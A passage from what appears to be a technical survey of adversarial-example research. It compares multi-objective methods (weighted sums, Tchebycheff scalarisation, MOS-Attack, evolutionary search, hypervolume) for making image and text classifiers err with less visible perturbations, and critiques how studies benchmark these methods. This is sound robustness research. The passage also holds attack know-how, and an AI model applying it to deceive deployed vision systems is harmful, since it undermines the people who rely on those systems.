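
Attacks on several models at once have a different problem, which is that the gradients can differ greatly in length. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) look for one perturbation, within a limit of 8 levels, that fools four classifiers, and treat each classifier's loss as a separate goal. The gradients with respect to the pixels had average cosine similarities of 0.34 to 0.44 between different classifiers, so the goals mostly agreed. But EfficientNet's gradient had an average length of 0.98, compared with 4.3 to 7.4 for the others.

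The minimum-norm method handles gradients of very different lengths badly, because it can give all the weight to the shorter one. For example, if two gradients have lengths 1 and 7 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.35, their inner product is 2.45. This exceeds the shorter gradient's squared length of 1, so the shortest weighted average is the shorter gradient alone. In the experiments, EfficientNet received 53% of the weight on average, and the attack fooled it on 56% of the images but GoogLeNet on only 37%.

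The method also takes no account of which classifiers the image already fools. Pushing the loss of a fooled classifier higher doesn't help to fool the rest, except as a safety margin. Bui and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the choice of weights. If *s* of the *m* goals are already met, the weights *w*, which are positive and add up to 1, minimise

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i g_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda\left[\sum_{\text{met}} w_i^2 + \frac{1}{m-s}\Big(1 - \sum_{\text{unmet}} w_i\Big)^2\right]$$

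where *gᵢ* is the gradient of goal *i*. Because the weights add up to 1, the round bracket is the total weight on goals already met. With two of four goals met and equal weights, the square bracket is 0.25. Cutting the weight on each met goal to 0.05 lowers it to 0.01. With λ = 0 this is the minimum-norm method, and as λ grows it approaches the same method applied to the unmet goals alone. In between, met goals keep a little weight so that they don't slip back.

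These are the shares of CIFAR-10 images that fooled all four classifiers, using cross-entropy as the attack loss. Adversarial training had hardened all the classifiers:

| Method | Four different networks | Four ResNet-18 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| PCGrad | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| CAGrad, from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent* | 30.2% | 35.2% |
| Minimum-norm method | 25.2% | 32.5% |
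| MinMax, which favours the goal doing worst | 35.8% | not reported |
| Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization | 38.0% | 41.0% |

PCGrad does no better than equal weights, which is expected when the gradients rarely conflict, because PCGrad only changes gradients that conflict. Checking the inner products and lengths of the gradients for a few images would show in advance which remedy might work.

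Fixed weights don't seem to explain the gain. Bui and colleagues tried four other sets of starting weights with a learning rate so low that the weights barely moved, and full success stayed between 28.2% and 29.1%. The sweep was narrow because all four sets favoured EfficientNet, but it is more than the evidence for GRASP includes.

These results still call for some caution. The new method leads MinMax by only 2.3 points, and the value λ = 100 came from tests that included this setting, where success rose from 29.1% at λ = 1 to 38.0% at λ = 100. The new method also took 1.96 seconds per image, compared with 0.64 for equal weights, and the table doesn't show how equal weights would perform with three times as many steps. The minimum-norm result may also depend on an incomplete solution for the weights, since different starting weights and learning rates moved it between 25.2% and 29.5%.

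The comparison omits a simpler alternative, a plain sum of clipped margins, in which fooled classifiers would also contribute no gradient unless they began classifying correctly again. Bui and colleagues tested a margin loss, but on one set of images they measured large gradients for goals already met, so the loss can't have been clipped at the point where a goal is met.

The results are more mixed for universal perturbations, where one perturbation has to work on a whole group of images. Success on every image in a group was so rare that Bui and colleagues report the average share of images fooled. These are the CIFAR-10 results by group size:

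| Method | ResNet-18: 4 images | 8 | 20 | EfficientNet: 4 images | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 37.5% | 30.3% | 24.3% | 44.9% | 39.0% | 33.5% |
| MinMax | 50.1% | 33.7% | 14.7% | 44.5% | 33.0% | 26.5% |
| Minimum-norm method | 43.8% | 35.9% | 26.8% | 45.3% | 39.3% | 33.5% |
| Task Oriented | 48.0% | 39.3% | 30.1% | 46.7% | 38.0% | 30.4% |

The minimum-norm method does well on ResNet-18 because the images that resist the attack tend to have the shortest gradients, so they happen to get the most weight. On EfficientNet, the task-oriented correction does worse than equal weights for groups of eight or more images, probably because one perturbation can't fool most of the images in a large group, and focusing on unmet goals then puts weight on images that can't be fooled. MinMax focuses even more on the worst case, and its results drop fastest as the groups grow. Favouring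 unmet goals makes most sense when the attack can realistically meet them all.

The gain also varies with the models and the type of attack. In a targeted attack on three hardened ImageNet classifiers, the share of images that fooled all three was only 0.1 percentage points higher with the task-oriented method than with equal weights. In an untargeted attack on a group of three that included one ordinary model, the task-oriented method led equal weights by 15.2 points, but the minimum-norm method without the correction was already 10.5 points ahead of equal weights.

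GRASP, which appeared two years later, has no rule of this kind. On StarGAN its edits differ on average by roughly eight to nine times the success threshold, depending on the dataset, so shifting effort to the visual terms once a photo passes the threshold could probably make the protection less visible. However, some of that surplus helps the defence survive blurring. After the strongest Gaussian blur in the tests, the difference fell from 0.47 to 0.30 and every defence still worked. After averaging over blocks of 5 × 5 pixels, it fell to 0.043 and only 26% of the defences worked. A rule that treats the defence as already achieved would have to check it on blurred copies as well as on the clean photo.

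## Computing a range of trade-offs in one run

Most of the methods so far return one perturbation per run, for one set of weights or limits. This suits users who know in advance how much visibility is acceptable. Many don't, and they can choose more easily once they see how much success each extra unit of visibility adds. Among the invented attacks, moving from D to F adds 8 points of visibility and 15 points of success. Moving from F to B adds only 4 points of visibility for the same gain, and moving from B to A adds 20. Users can't work out these figures from the weights alone, but if they saw them, they would probably choose B.

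An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation gives the whole curve of success rate against perturbation size in one run. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses such attacks for this purpose. If the smallest perturbations found for four photos have sizes 1, 2, 2.5 and 4, the success rate is 25% at a limit of 1 and 75% at a limit of 2.5. The true minimum for each photo may be smaller than the size found, so the curve can understate the success rate at a given limit but not overstate it. This method doesn't work when the user also cares about output quality or about how confident the wrong answer is.

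### The largest weighted shortfall

Tchebycheff scalarisation combines the goals with a maximum instead of a sum. It starts from the ideal point, which lists the best value that each goal could reach by itself. With goals *fᵢ* to minimise, ideal values *zᵢ*\* and positive weights λᵢ, it minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\max_i\; \lambda_i\,\big(f_i(\delta) - z_i^*\big)$$

For the invented attacks, the ideal point combines A's failure rate of 5% with D's visibility of 8%. F is 30 points above the ideal on failure and 8 above it on visibility. With a weight of 1 on failure and 4 on visibility, F scores 32, the larger of its two weighted gaps. D and E score 45, B scores 48, C scores 88 and A scores 128. F has the lowest score for every visibility weight between 2.5 and about 5.6, though it minimises no weighted sum.

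The same happens on the linear classifier, where a plain sum of the distance *r* and the correct class's probability *p* skipped the decision boundary at *r* = 2. The ideal values are 0 for both goals. With a weight of 0.25 on distance and 1 on probability, the scores are:

| Distance *r* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25*r* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| *p* | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
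| Larger of the two | 0.98 | 0.88 | **0.50** | 0.75 | 1.00 |

One term rises with distance and the other falls, so the larger of the two is lowest where they cross. A user can move the crossing to a different distance *r* by setting the distance weight to *p*/*r*, which is 0.88 for *r* = 1 and 0.04 for *r* = 3. This works for every distance above zero, but evenly spaced weights still give unevenly spaced distances.

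*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites the general theorem that an outcome is weakly Pareto-optimal exactly when it minimises the Tchebycheff formula for some weights. Ties can therefore still produce a dominated result. If the visibility weight for the invented attacks is 8, D and E tie at 45 because E's worse visibility does not affect the maximum, so the search may return E.

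### Why the maximum needs smoothing

The maximum has a corner wherever two terms tie, and the best solution usually lies on such a corner. On either side, the gradient comes only from the larger term. If a search on the linear classifier starts at *r* = 1.9 and moves by 0.4 times the slope, it goes to 2.1, 2.0 and 2.2, then repeats those three values forever. Shrinking the steps lets the search converge, but slowly. For convex goals, Lin and colleagues report that reaching an error of *e* takes on the order of 1/*e*² iterations, compared with 1/*e* for a smooth function. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 would take 10,000 iterations instead of 100.

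Their remedy replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation:

$$\mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i\,(f_i(\delta) - z_i^*)}{\mu}\right)$$

The gradient now combines the gradients of all the terms. The largest term counts most, and the constant μ sets by how much. On the linear classifier, the minimum is at a distance of 2.01 with μ = 0.01 and 2.09 with μ = 0.1. With μ = 1, the formula behaves much like a plain sum. Its true minimum is at 2.56, but gradient descent from the unaltered photo doesn't move at all, because the probability curve is again too flat at the start.

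Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a small enough μ makes every Pareto-optimal point reachable. Smoothing also removes ties like the one between D and E, because every term with a positive weight contributes. These guarantees apply to the true minimum, which gradient descent may not find.

In their test on indoor scenes, they trained one network for three tasks and compared it with separately trained networks. On average, the single network did 5.7% worse with the plain maximum, 8.5% better with the smoothed maximum, and 0.9% better with an equal-weight sum. The gap between the plain and smoothed versions is good evidence that smoothing matters. The test doesn't settle whether the method beats a weighted sum, because nobody tuned the sum's weights.

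The formula can also be used to train a model that takes any set of weights as input and outputs the matching solution. After training, each new trade-off requires only a single pass through the model. Lin and colleagues tried this on 11 small design and test problems and compared the resulting fronts with the true ones. Training with the smoothed formula came closest on ten, while a plain weighted sum was slightly better on the other, the design of a hatch cover. These problems are far smaller than an attack on an image, so the result is encouraging at most.

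### Several attack losses at once

The number of solutions needed to cover a whole front grows exponentially with the number of goals, as does the number of settings in a grid of weights. *Few for Many* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes finding a few solutions such that at least one of them does well on each goal.

*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to adversarial examples, using eight attack losses as the goals. Four are established losses, including cross-entropy and the margin, and four come from automated searches for better loss functions. All eight are proxies for whether the classifier errs, and a fixed budget limits how visible the perturbation is, so MOS-Attack doesn't compute a trade-off between strength and imperceptibility.

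Using several losses makes sense because a perturbation that fails under one may succeed under another, and the tester needs only one success. The attack optimises *K* perturbations of the same image together and maximises

$$\min_i\, \max_k\, f_i(\delta_k)$$

where *fᵢ* is loss *i*, written so that higher means a stronger attack. Suppose one perturbation has losses of 5, 1 and 4, and another has 2, 6 and 3. The best value for each loss is 5, 6 and 4, so the score is 4, and the search works next on the third loss. Smoothing both the maximum and the minimum gives

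$$g = -\mu \log \sum_i \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_i(\delta_k)/\mu}\Big)^{-1}$$

which MOS-Attack maximises with APGD's momentum and step-size rules, clipping each perturbation to the budget separately.

The same formula would be useless for the trade-off between strength and visibility. With two perturbations, one could change nothing and the other could add loud noise, and each would perfectly satisfy one of the goals.

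Guo and colleagues describe the method as free of parameters because they set all the weights to 1, but that is still a choice of weights, and the losses have very different scales. One of the searched losses, as printed, adds exp(10*p*/*p*_max) over all classes, where *p*_max is the highest class probability. The top class alone contributes *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, while another searched loss is always below 1. The larger loss can never be the minimum, so it has practically no influence unless the code rescales it.

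The tests cover 17 hardened classifiers, 12 for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels and five for ImageNet with a budget of 4. With five perturbations per image, MOS-Attack's success rate was 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points higher than that of APGD on cross-entropy with five restarts. It also beat ACG, a stronger single-loss attack that took twice as many steps, on all 17 models. The CIFAR-10 rates are shares of all 10,000 test images, so they presumably include images that the models mislabel even without an attack.

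MOS-Attack gives almost the same result as running eight separate APGD attacks, one per loss, and counting an image as fooled if any of them succeeds. The difference was at most 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet, and MOS-Attack was ahead on ten of the 17 models. It needs less computation because it optimises five perturbations instead of eight.

Guo and colleagues also use the method to find which losses are compatible. They run it with eight perturbations and scale each loss to between 0 and 1. They then select a small subset of perturbations that still scores well on every loss, using an optimisation that penalises the number of perturbations. For each perturbation in the subset, they record the losses on which it reaches more than 75% of the best value. About 60% of these perturbations did well on all eight losses, so the losses seldom conflict. This explains why using one perturbation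 per image instead of five lowered the result on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.41 points.

The remaining perturbations fell mainly into two patterns. One combined the four established losses with two searched ones, and the other combined the other two searched losses. Guo and colleagues chose three searched losses that span both groups and compared them with three established losses from a single group:

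| Success rate | CIFAR-10, model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only, five restarts | 31.62% | 32.07% | 30.72% | 59.12% |
| Three established losses, *K* = 3 | 31.47% | 31.83% | 30.43% | 59.24% |
| Three searched losses, *K* = 3 | 33.60% | 33.93% | 33.07% | 61.08% |
| All eight losses, *K* = 5 | 33.51% | 33.92% | 33.10% | 61.14% |

Three well-chosen losses are evidently enough, but combining three established losses did no better than cross-entropy alone. This suggests that most of the gain comes from the searched losses rather than from how MOS-Attack combines them. In the eight separate attacks, the best single loss was also a searched one on every model. There is no comparison with an attack that uses only the best searched loss, with five restarts.

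### Evolving a population

Evolutionary search can produce a range of trade-offs between strength and visibility without gradients. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations. In each round, it creates new candidates by mixing existing ones (crossover) and changing them at random (mutation), runs the model on each new candidate to score it on every goal, and chooses which candidates to keep.

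Non-dominated sorting is a common way to make that decision. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the first front. The algorithm sets them aside, and the non-dominated candidates among the rest form the second front, and so on. Of the six invented attacks, A, B, D and F form the first front, and C and E the second. If only three can survive, NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm, keeps the two ends, A and D. It then picks B over F, because B's neighbours on the front are further apart. Favouring sparse regions in this way spreads the population along the front. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) instead orders the members of a front at random in its adversarial attacks, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one type of attack.

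Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020), in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, use a different algorithm, MOEA/D, which splits the task into many Tchebycheff problems with different weights. Each problem has its own current solution and a list of neighbours with similar weights. In every generation, the algorithm

1. selects about a fifth of the problems;
2. builds a new candidate for each by adding a multiple of the difference between two other solutions, usually neighbours, to some of its values;
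3. mutates the candidate and runs the classifier on it;
4. replaces a neighbouring solution if the candidate scores better under that neighbour's weights.

Good ideas thus spread between similar trade-offs, which separate runs with different weights don't allow.

In one experiment, the goals were to change few pixels of a frog image and keep the total change small, and the classifier's probability for "frog" had to fall below 20%. With 500 solutions and 1,000 generations, the search found examples that changed from 15 to over 400 pixels. Three of them, which the classifier called "deer" with 42% to 50% confidence, had visibly different noise patterns.

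In another experiment, Suzuki and colleagues looked for a perturbation that would still fool the classifier when the image was rotated. They minimised the average probability of "frog" over many angles, the standard deviation of that probability and the total change to the image. They included the standard deviation because a low average can hide a few angles at which the attack fails. For the example they picked, the probability of "frog" stayed below 6% at all nine angles reported. The classifier labelled the unaltered image a cat at two of those angles, so only the other seven are informative.

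For larger photos, they added the unaltered photo to the starting population. It is useless as an attack, but it marks the low-visibility end of the front, and including it made the trade-off clearer in the search results.

The evidence is limited to a handful of images, with no success rates. The search also takes roughly 100,000 queries for one image of 32 × 32 pixels, because it generates about 100 new candidates in each of 1,000 generations. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) points out that evolutionary search does not guarantee that the final population lies on the true front.

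### Success before size

Many attackers don't want a range of trade-offs. If success just means a wrong label, the Pareto front of success against perturbation size for one photo has only two points, the unaltered photo and the smallest perturbation that works. Ordinary Pareto dominance treats the two goals equally, so the search can keep a tiny perturbation that fails alongside a larger one that succeeds, and it continues using queries on the one that fails.

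Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, rank every successful perturbation above every failed one. Among successful perturbations, a smaller L2 norm ranks higher, and among failed ones, a lower attack loss ranks higher. This rule orders any two candidates except exact ties, so the search returns a single solution rather than a Pareto front.

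Their attack may change at most 24 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, pushing each colour value towards an extreme or leaving it alone. The population has two members. Mutation replaces some of the pixels with random others. Leaving out crossover made no difference, which isn't surprising with so few candidates to mix. With 1,000 queries per attack, these are the results on a hardened classifier (the paper's caption seems to swap the two kinds of attack, so the labels here follow its text):

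| Method | Untargeted success | Pixels changed | Targeted success | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success first | 84.4% | 15.0 | 44.2% | 18.4 |
| Ordinary dominance | 82.5% | 19.6 | 8.6% | 23.5 |
| Sparse-RS with the success-first rule | 83.5% | 21.1 | 44.2% | 21.2 |

Williams and Li adapted Sparse-RS, an earlier random search, to use their rule. The adapted version succeeds about as often as their own attack but changes more pixels, so the rule seems to account for the success rate and the rest of their method for the smaller perturbations. Oddly, though, the two attacks' targeted success rates agree to a tenth of a point on both this classifier and a second one.

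The order of the goals hardly affects the success rate of untargeted attacks but greatly affects that of targeted ones. This is probably because the loss in a targeted attack has to fall a long way before the target class becomes the top prediction, and failed candidates with small perturbations can fill the population in the meantime. The test used a population of two, which is too small to hold a range of trade-offs, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary dominance would do with 500 candidates.

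The reported L2 norms are also hard to interpret. Changing 24 pixels by at most 1 in each of three colours gives a norm of at most 8.5, but the table lists values up to 21. These values may be squared norms.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, rank the goals less strictly for attacks on text. Their algorithm, HydraText, replaces words in a film review or news item so that a classifier mislabels it. It treats attack strength and the number of replaced words as equal goals, and uses similarity of meaning only to break ties. The strength score rises as the correct label becomes less probable, but every successful attack gets the same top score. A success with fewer replaced words therefore dominates one with more, and at most one success remains at the end.

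Unlike Williams and Li's rule, this one keeps failures that replace fewer words, because adding one word to such a text may produce a success with fewer changes than the current best. In tests on 44,237 texts, HydraText's success rates were competitive with those of five earlier attacks, and its changes were less noticeable. A study with human readers supported the claim about noticeability.

*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* prioritises low visibility instead, arguing that reducing visibility below a certain limit is pointless. Its evolutionary search maximises misclassification minus a penalty for any perturbation size above the limit, which falls from 85 to 35 during the run. After 64 generations, a single perturbation applied to all images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9%. The paper does not reliably show whether a limit works better than a Pareto search,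 because it describes earlier experiments in two places and gives opposite findings.

### What each approach costs

The work per image differs by orders of magnitude, and so does what the user gets for it:

| Approach | Work per image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five weighted sums, 1,000 steps each | 5,000 gradients | up to five trade-offs, none of them unsupported |
| Five smoothed Tchebycheff problems, 1,000 steps each | 5,000 gradients | up to five trade-offs, including unsupported ones |
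| MOS-Attack, five perturbations, 50 steps | 250 gradients | five attempts at the same budget |
| Suzuki and colleagues' frog image | about 100,000 queries | up to 500 trade-offs |
| Williams and Li | 1,000 queries (CIFAR-10) or 5,000 (ImageNet) | one small perturbation |

Computing a gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, while a query takes only a forward pass. Optimizing five weighted sums therefore takes about 10,000 passes, a tenth of the evolutionary search's total. The evolutionary search can need fewer passes per trade-off, 200 if all 500 solutions are different and useful, but few people need that many versions of one photo.

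Smoothed Tchebycheff problems take about as much computation per step as weighted sums, because both need only the gradient of a single number. Methods that compute each goal's gradient separately can be much slower. When Lin and colleagues trained a network on 11 tasks, the minimum-norm method took 5.7 times as long as the smoothed formula, and PCGrad took 4.9 times as long.

A tester with access to gradients and two or three smooth goals has little reason to use evolutionary search. Solving five to ten Tchebycheff problems or fixed-limit problems, each starting from the previous result, should show well enough how much one goal worsens as another improves. Evolutionary search is worth considering when the model returns only its predictions, or when a goal such as the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient. Even then, 1,000 photos would take 100 million queries at Suzuki and colleagues'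 settings and one million at Williams and Li's CIFAR-10 limit, so it makes sense to compute full fronts for a few photos, use them to choose a trade-off, and search for only that trade-off on the rest.

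## Comparing attacks by their trade-off curves

Most papers report each attack at a single budget, which gives only one point on its trade-off curve. Researchers disagree about what such points show for transfer attacks, which a tester computes on a surrogate model and tries on other models. The attacks that fool unseen models most often tend to be the most visible when compared at equal budgets, but they tend to be the least visible when compared at equal success rates.

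### Equal budgets or equal success

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, 2023) tested 23 transfer attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photos, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an L∞ limit of 16 levels. Almost all of them scored worse than plain PGD on five measures of visibility: PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, FID and the colour difference CIEDE2000. They concluded that transfer attacks sacrifice imperceptibility for success, and that an L∞ limit alone is not enough to compare them.

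Dai and colleagues reply that PGD's images look clean at 16 levels because the attack achieves little there, with an average success rate of 32%. They ran the attacks at budgets from 2 to 32 levels and found that stronger attacks reached 32% with much smaller budgets, where they scored better than PGD. To reach 50% success, MI-FGSM needs a budget of 22 levels, while MDCSMEF, which averages gradients over points near the image and adapts the step for each pixel, needs only 6. A perturbation of at most 6 levels has a PSNR of at least 32.6 dB, but MI-FGSM's PSNR is already down to 26.9 dB at 16 levels.

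The results of Zhao and colleagues allow an independent check, because they repeated their tests at 8 levels. The success rates below are averages over four models that the attacks did not use (DenseNet-121, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and a vision transformer):

| Attack | Budget | Average success | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8 | 36.3% | 33.7 | 0.058 | 15.2 |
| | 16 | 54.3% | 28.1 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
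| TI (shifts the image before computing gradients) | 8 | 57.8% | 33.3 | 0.063 | 29.3 |
| | 16 | 72.6% | 27.9 | 0.178 | 54.7 |
| FIA (disrupts the surrogate's important features) | 8 | 63.1% | 31.9 | 0.086 | 85.8 |
| | 16 | 86.2% | 26.5 | 0.225 | 139.5 |
| GAP (trains a network to produce perturbations) | 8 | 34.2% | 30.2 | 0.125 | 56.6 |
| | 16 | 67.4% | 25.2 | 0.285 | 146.0 |

TI with a budget of 8 levels beats PGD with a budget of 16 on average success and on all five measures, so Dai and colleagues are right about this pair. At equal budgets, TI is slightly worse than PGD on PSNR and LPIPS, and clearly worse only on FID.

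FID sometimes ranks attacks differently from the other measures. At 8 levels, FIA and four other attacks fool each of the four models more often than PGD does at 16. All five also score better than PGD on every measure except FID, on which they score worse. FID compares whole sets of images, so a faint pattern that recurs in every photo can raise it a lot, though the pattern matters less to somebody who sees a single photo.

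GAP is an exception. It is stronger than PGD at 16 levels but slightly weaker at 8, where its images also score worse on all five measures. If GAP's success rate and LPIPS rise evenly between the two budgets, its LPIPS is about 0.22 when it matches PGD's success rate of 54.3%, compared with 0.175 for PGD. An attack that is stronger at one budget therefore doesn't always have a better trade-off curve. Dai and colleagues tested no attacks of this kind.

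Their claim that the conflict is an artefact of fixed budgets also goes too far. The sweep shows that some attacks have better curves than others, but each attack becomes more visible as its budget grows. A fixed budget remains the right choice for testing whether a model withstands every change of up to 8 levels, because visibility doesn't matter for that test. Someone choosing an attack for a given success rate needs to compare attacks at that rate.

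Dai and colleagues also used equal success to compare attacks that include ST, their penalty on the largest pixel change, with three attacks designed for stealth. With a vision transformer as the surrogate and about 63% success, they report:

| Attack | LPIPS (lower is better) | NIQE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PS Attack | 0.320 | 8.23 |
| TESSER | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| CAME | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| MDCSMEF with ST | 0.113 | 5.28 |
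| OPS with ST | 0.042 | 4.83 |

OPS with ST has an LPIPS 73% lower than the best of the three rivals. The penalty can explain little of that lead, because at 16 levels it lowered LPIPS by only 7.1% on average across the three attacks tested on this surrogate. Most of the lead probably comes from OPS itself, which was already the strongest attack in the study and so needs a smaller budget. The choice of attack also seems to matter more than the penalty at 50% success on the ResNet-50 surrogate, where adding ST reduced the budget MI-FGSM needed from 22 levels to 20 and left MDCSMEF's at 6.

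### The front depends on the measure

Dai and colleagues' results for the seven attacks without ST, all at 16 levels, show how much the choice of visibility measure matters:

| Attack | Success | LPIPS | FID | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.98% | 0.155 | 40.89 | 8.29 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.86% | 0.289 | 59.85 | 13.08 |
| MDCSMI | 46.66% | 0.343 | 73.25 | 23.74 |
| DIM | 57.05% | 0.296 | 76.38 | 10.34 |
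| GRA | 74.69% | 0.262 | 97.45 | 7.88 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.16% | 0.214 | 112.28 | 7.08 |
| OPS | 96.10% | 0.293 | 143.21 | 6.75 |

Compared on success and LPIPS, only PGD, MDCSMEF and OPS are undominated, because MDCSMEF beats the other four attacks on both measures. On success and FID, all seven are undominated, because FID rises with every gain in success. On success and NIQE, OPS dominates all the others. A paper could therefore truthfully describe the same attack as on the Pareto front or as dominated, depending on which measure it chose.

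If all the measures count as separate goals, an attack needs to be best on only one of them to avoid being dominated. Adding measures therefore makes it easier to stay on the front, so being on a front with ten goals is only weak evidence that an attack is good.

These fronts also cover only one budget. No attack dominates PGD on LPIPS at that budget, but on the full curves stronger attacks reach its success rate with better scores.

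### Reducing a front to one number

Hypervolume summarises a set of results as the size of the region they dominate. With two goals, each result dominates the rectangle between it and a reference point, which represents a result so bad that anything worse adds nothing to the total. The hypervolume is the combined area of these rectangles, counting overlaps once.

Take a success rate of 0% and an LPIPS of 0.4 as the reference point for the seven attacks. PGD's rectangle is 0.3198 wide and 0.4 − 0.155 = 0.245 high. MDCSMEF extends the region to a success rate of 0.8116 at a height of 0.186, and OPS extends it to 0.9610 at a height of 0.107. The total is

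$$0.3198 \times 0.245 + 0.4918 \times 0.186 + 0.1494 \times 0.107 \approx 0.186$$

The four dominated attacks add nothing. The same calculation for the seven attacks with ST gives 0.208, about 12% more.

The reference point can decide which attack looks best. The table gives the area for each undominated attack alone and for the whole set:

| Reference LPIPS | PGD | MDCSMEF | OPS | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
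| 0.25 | **0.030** | 0.029 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 0.4 | 0.078 | **0.151** | 0.103 | 0.186 |
| 1.0 | 0.270 | 0.638 | **0.679** | 0.762 |

Each of the three attacks ranks first once. A strict reference favors low visibility and excludes OPS entirely, while a lax one makes differences in LPIPS small compared with differences in success. The reference should be the worst result the user would accept, and researchers should fix it before they see the scores. Even then, a larger area may come from a part of the curve that the user doesn't need, so the area can't replace the curve itself.

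### An area for a model's robustness

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, use a similar area to score models instead of attacks. For each image, they look for the perturbation that lowers the model's confidence most at each budget. Confidence here means the probability of the correct class minus the highest other probability, with negative values set to zero. If *F*(*z*) is the lowest confidence at budget *z*, their "adversarial hypervolume" is roughly

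$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\!\left(\frac{i\,\epsilon}{N}\right)$$

with *N* = 10 budgets up to a maximum ε. They average it over the test images. A high value means that the model stays confident and correct as the budget grows, at least against the attack used, since a weak attack would inflate the score.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that keep the correct label at one budget. Unlike adversarial hypervolume, it can't distinguish a model that fails just below that budget from one that fails at the slightest change. But adversarial hypervolume also increases with the model's confidence. The linear classifier from earlier sections, whose boundary is at a distance of 2, scores 0.28 with a maximum budget of 4. Doubling its logits raises the score to 0.36, although this doesn't change the predicted label under any perturbation.

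This happens with real networks too. Guo and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with and without additional synthetic images. Without them, its robust accuracy at 8 levels fell from 54.7% to 40.8%, but its adversarial hypervolume rose from 0.462 to 0.563. They suspect overconfidence is the cause and recommend reporting both measures. The two measures also rank some published models differently. One hardened network had a robust accuracy of 72.4% and a hypervolume of 0.429, while another had 61.8% and 0.499.

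Guo and colleagues' results for weak defences are harder to interpret. JPEG compression, feature squeezing and spatial smoothing each raised an undefended model's robust accuracy at 8 levels, from 0% to between 1.6% and 5.9%. All three lowered the hypervolume, which fell from 0.061 to 0.0001 with JPEG compression. Guo and colleagues take the hypervolume as a sign that these defences resist minor noise, but the drop suggests the opposite.

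### Giving the older attack a fair chance

A better curve only shows that a new idea works if the older attack had the same resources. Several attacks compute gradients on randomly altered copies of the image and average them, and more copies help all of them. In a test on transfer from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, Zhao and colleagues found that VT, with 20 copies, succeeded on 68.6% of photos and the older DI, with one copy, on 65.4%. With 20 copies, DI reached 76.5%. When all five attacks of this type used the same number of copies, the two oldest did best.

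Zhao and colleagues judge that only about half of the earlier comparisons were fair. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), another benchmark, implements more than 30 methods to compare them fairly. A third benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), also finds signs that some earlier comparisons were unfair.

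Giving every attack the same number of steps isn't necessarily fair either. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, attacks with momentum transferred best within the first ten steps and often less well after that, while most other types needed about 50 steps to converge. Dai and colleagues gave all their attacks ten steps, which may have been too few for PGD. MDCSMEF and OPS sample several points near the image in each step, so each of their steps takes more computation than one of PGD's.

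Step size raises a similar question about *AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), which uses the mathematics of diffusion models to attack a known classifier. The attack mixes the photo with fixed random noise and then removes that noise in many small steps, which by itself would return the original photo. At each step it alters the noise using the gradient of ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the correct class. A limit keeps each alteration small. The result is the photo plus a weighted sum of all the alterations.

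AdvAD succeeded on an average of 99.9% of photos across four models. Its perturbations had a mean L2 norm of 1.34, and its PSNR was 49.7 dB, which means that pixel values typically changed by less than one level. Li and colleagues report that its success rate was 17.3 percentage points higher than that of earlier imperceptible attacks and its PSNR 4.8 dB higher. They credit the diffusion framework for the small perturbations.

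However, AdvAD also differs from ordinary PGD in simpler ways. It uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, so pixels with small gradients move little. The gradient of its loss with respect to the correct class's logit has size *p*, the probability of that class, so the steps shrink as the attack succeeds. For the cross-entropy that PGD maximizes, this gradient has size 1 − *p* and grows. Testing whether the diffusion framework matters requires a version of PGD that uses AdvAD's loss, the raw gradient and equally small steps. If that version traces the same trade-off curve, the framework is a way of deriving a good step schedule and not a separate source of imperceptibility.

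Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation belong in the comparison too. In Rony and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, DDN's mean L2 norm was less than a third of what AdvAD's was in separate tests. The models and images differed, and AdvAD rounds its results to whole pixel levels, so this doesn't prove that DDN is better. It does show that comparing an attack only with others designed for stealth isn't enough.

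### A procedure for reporting

These problems suggest a procedure for anyone who compares attacks:

1. Run each attack at several budgets, from one that achieves almost nothing to one at which success levels off. Increase the step size with the budget, because ten steps of 1.6 levels can't move a pixel by more than 16.
2. Match the attacks on one goal and compare them on the other. Do this at two or more levels, in case the curves cross as GAP's and PGD's success rates do.
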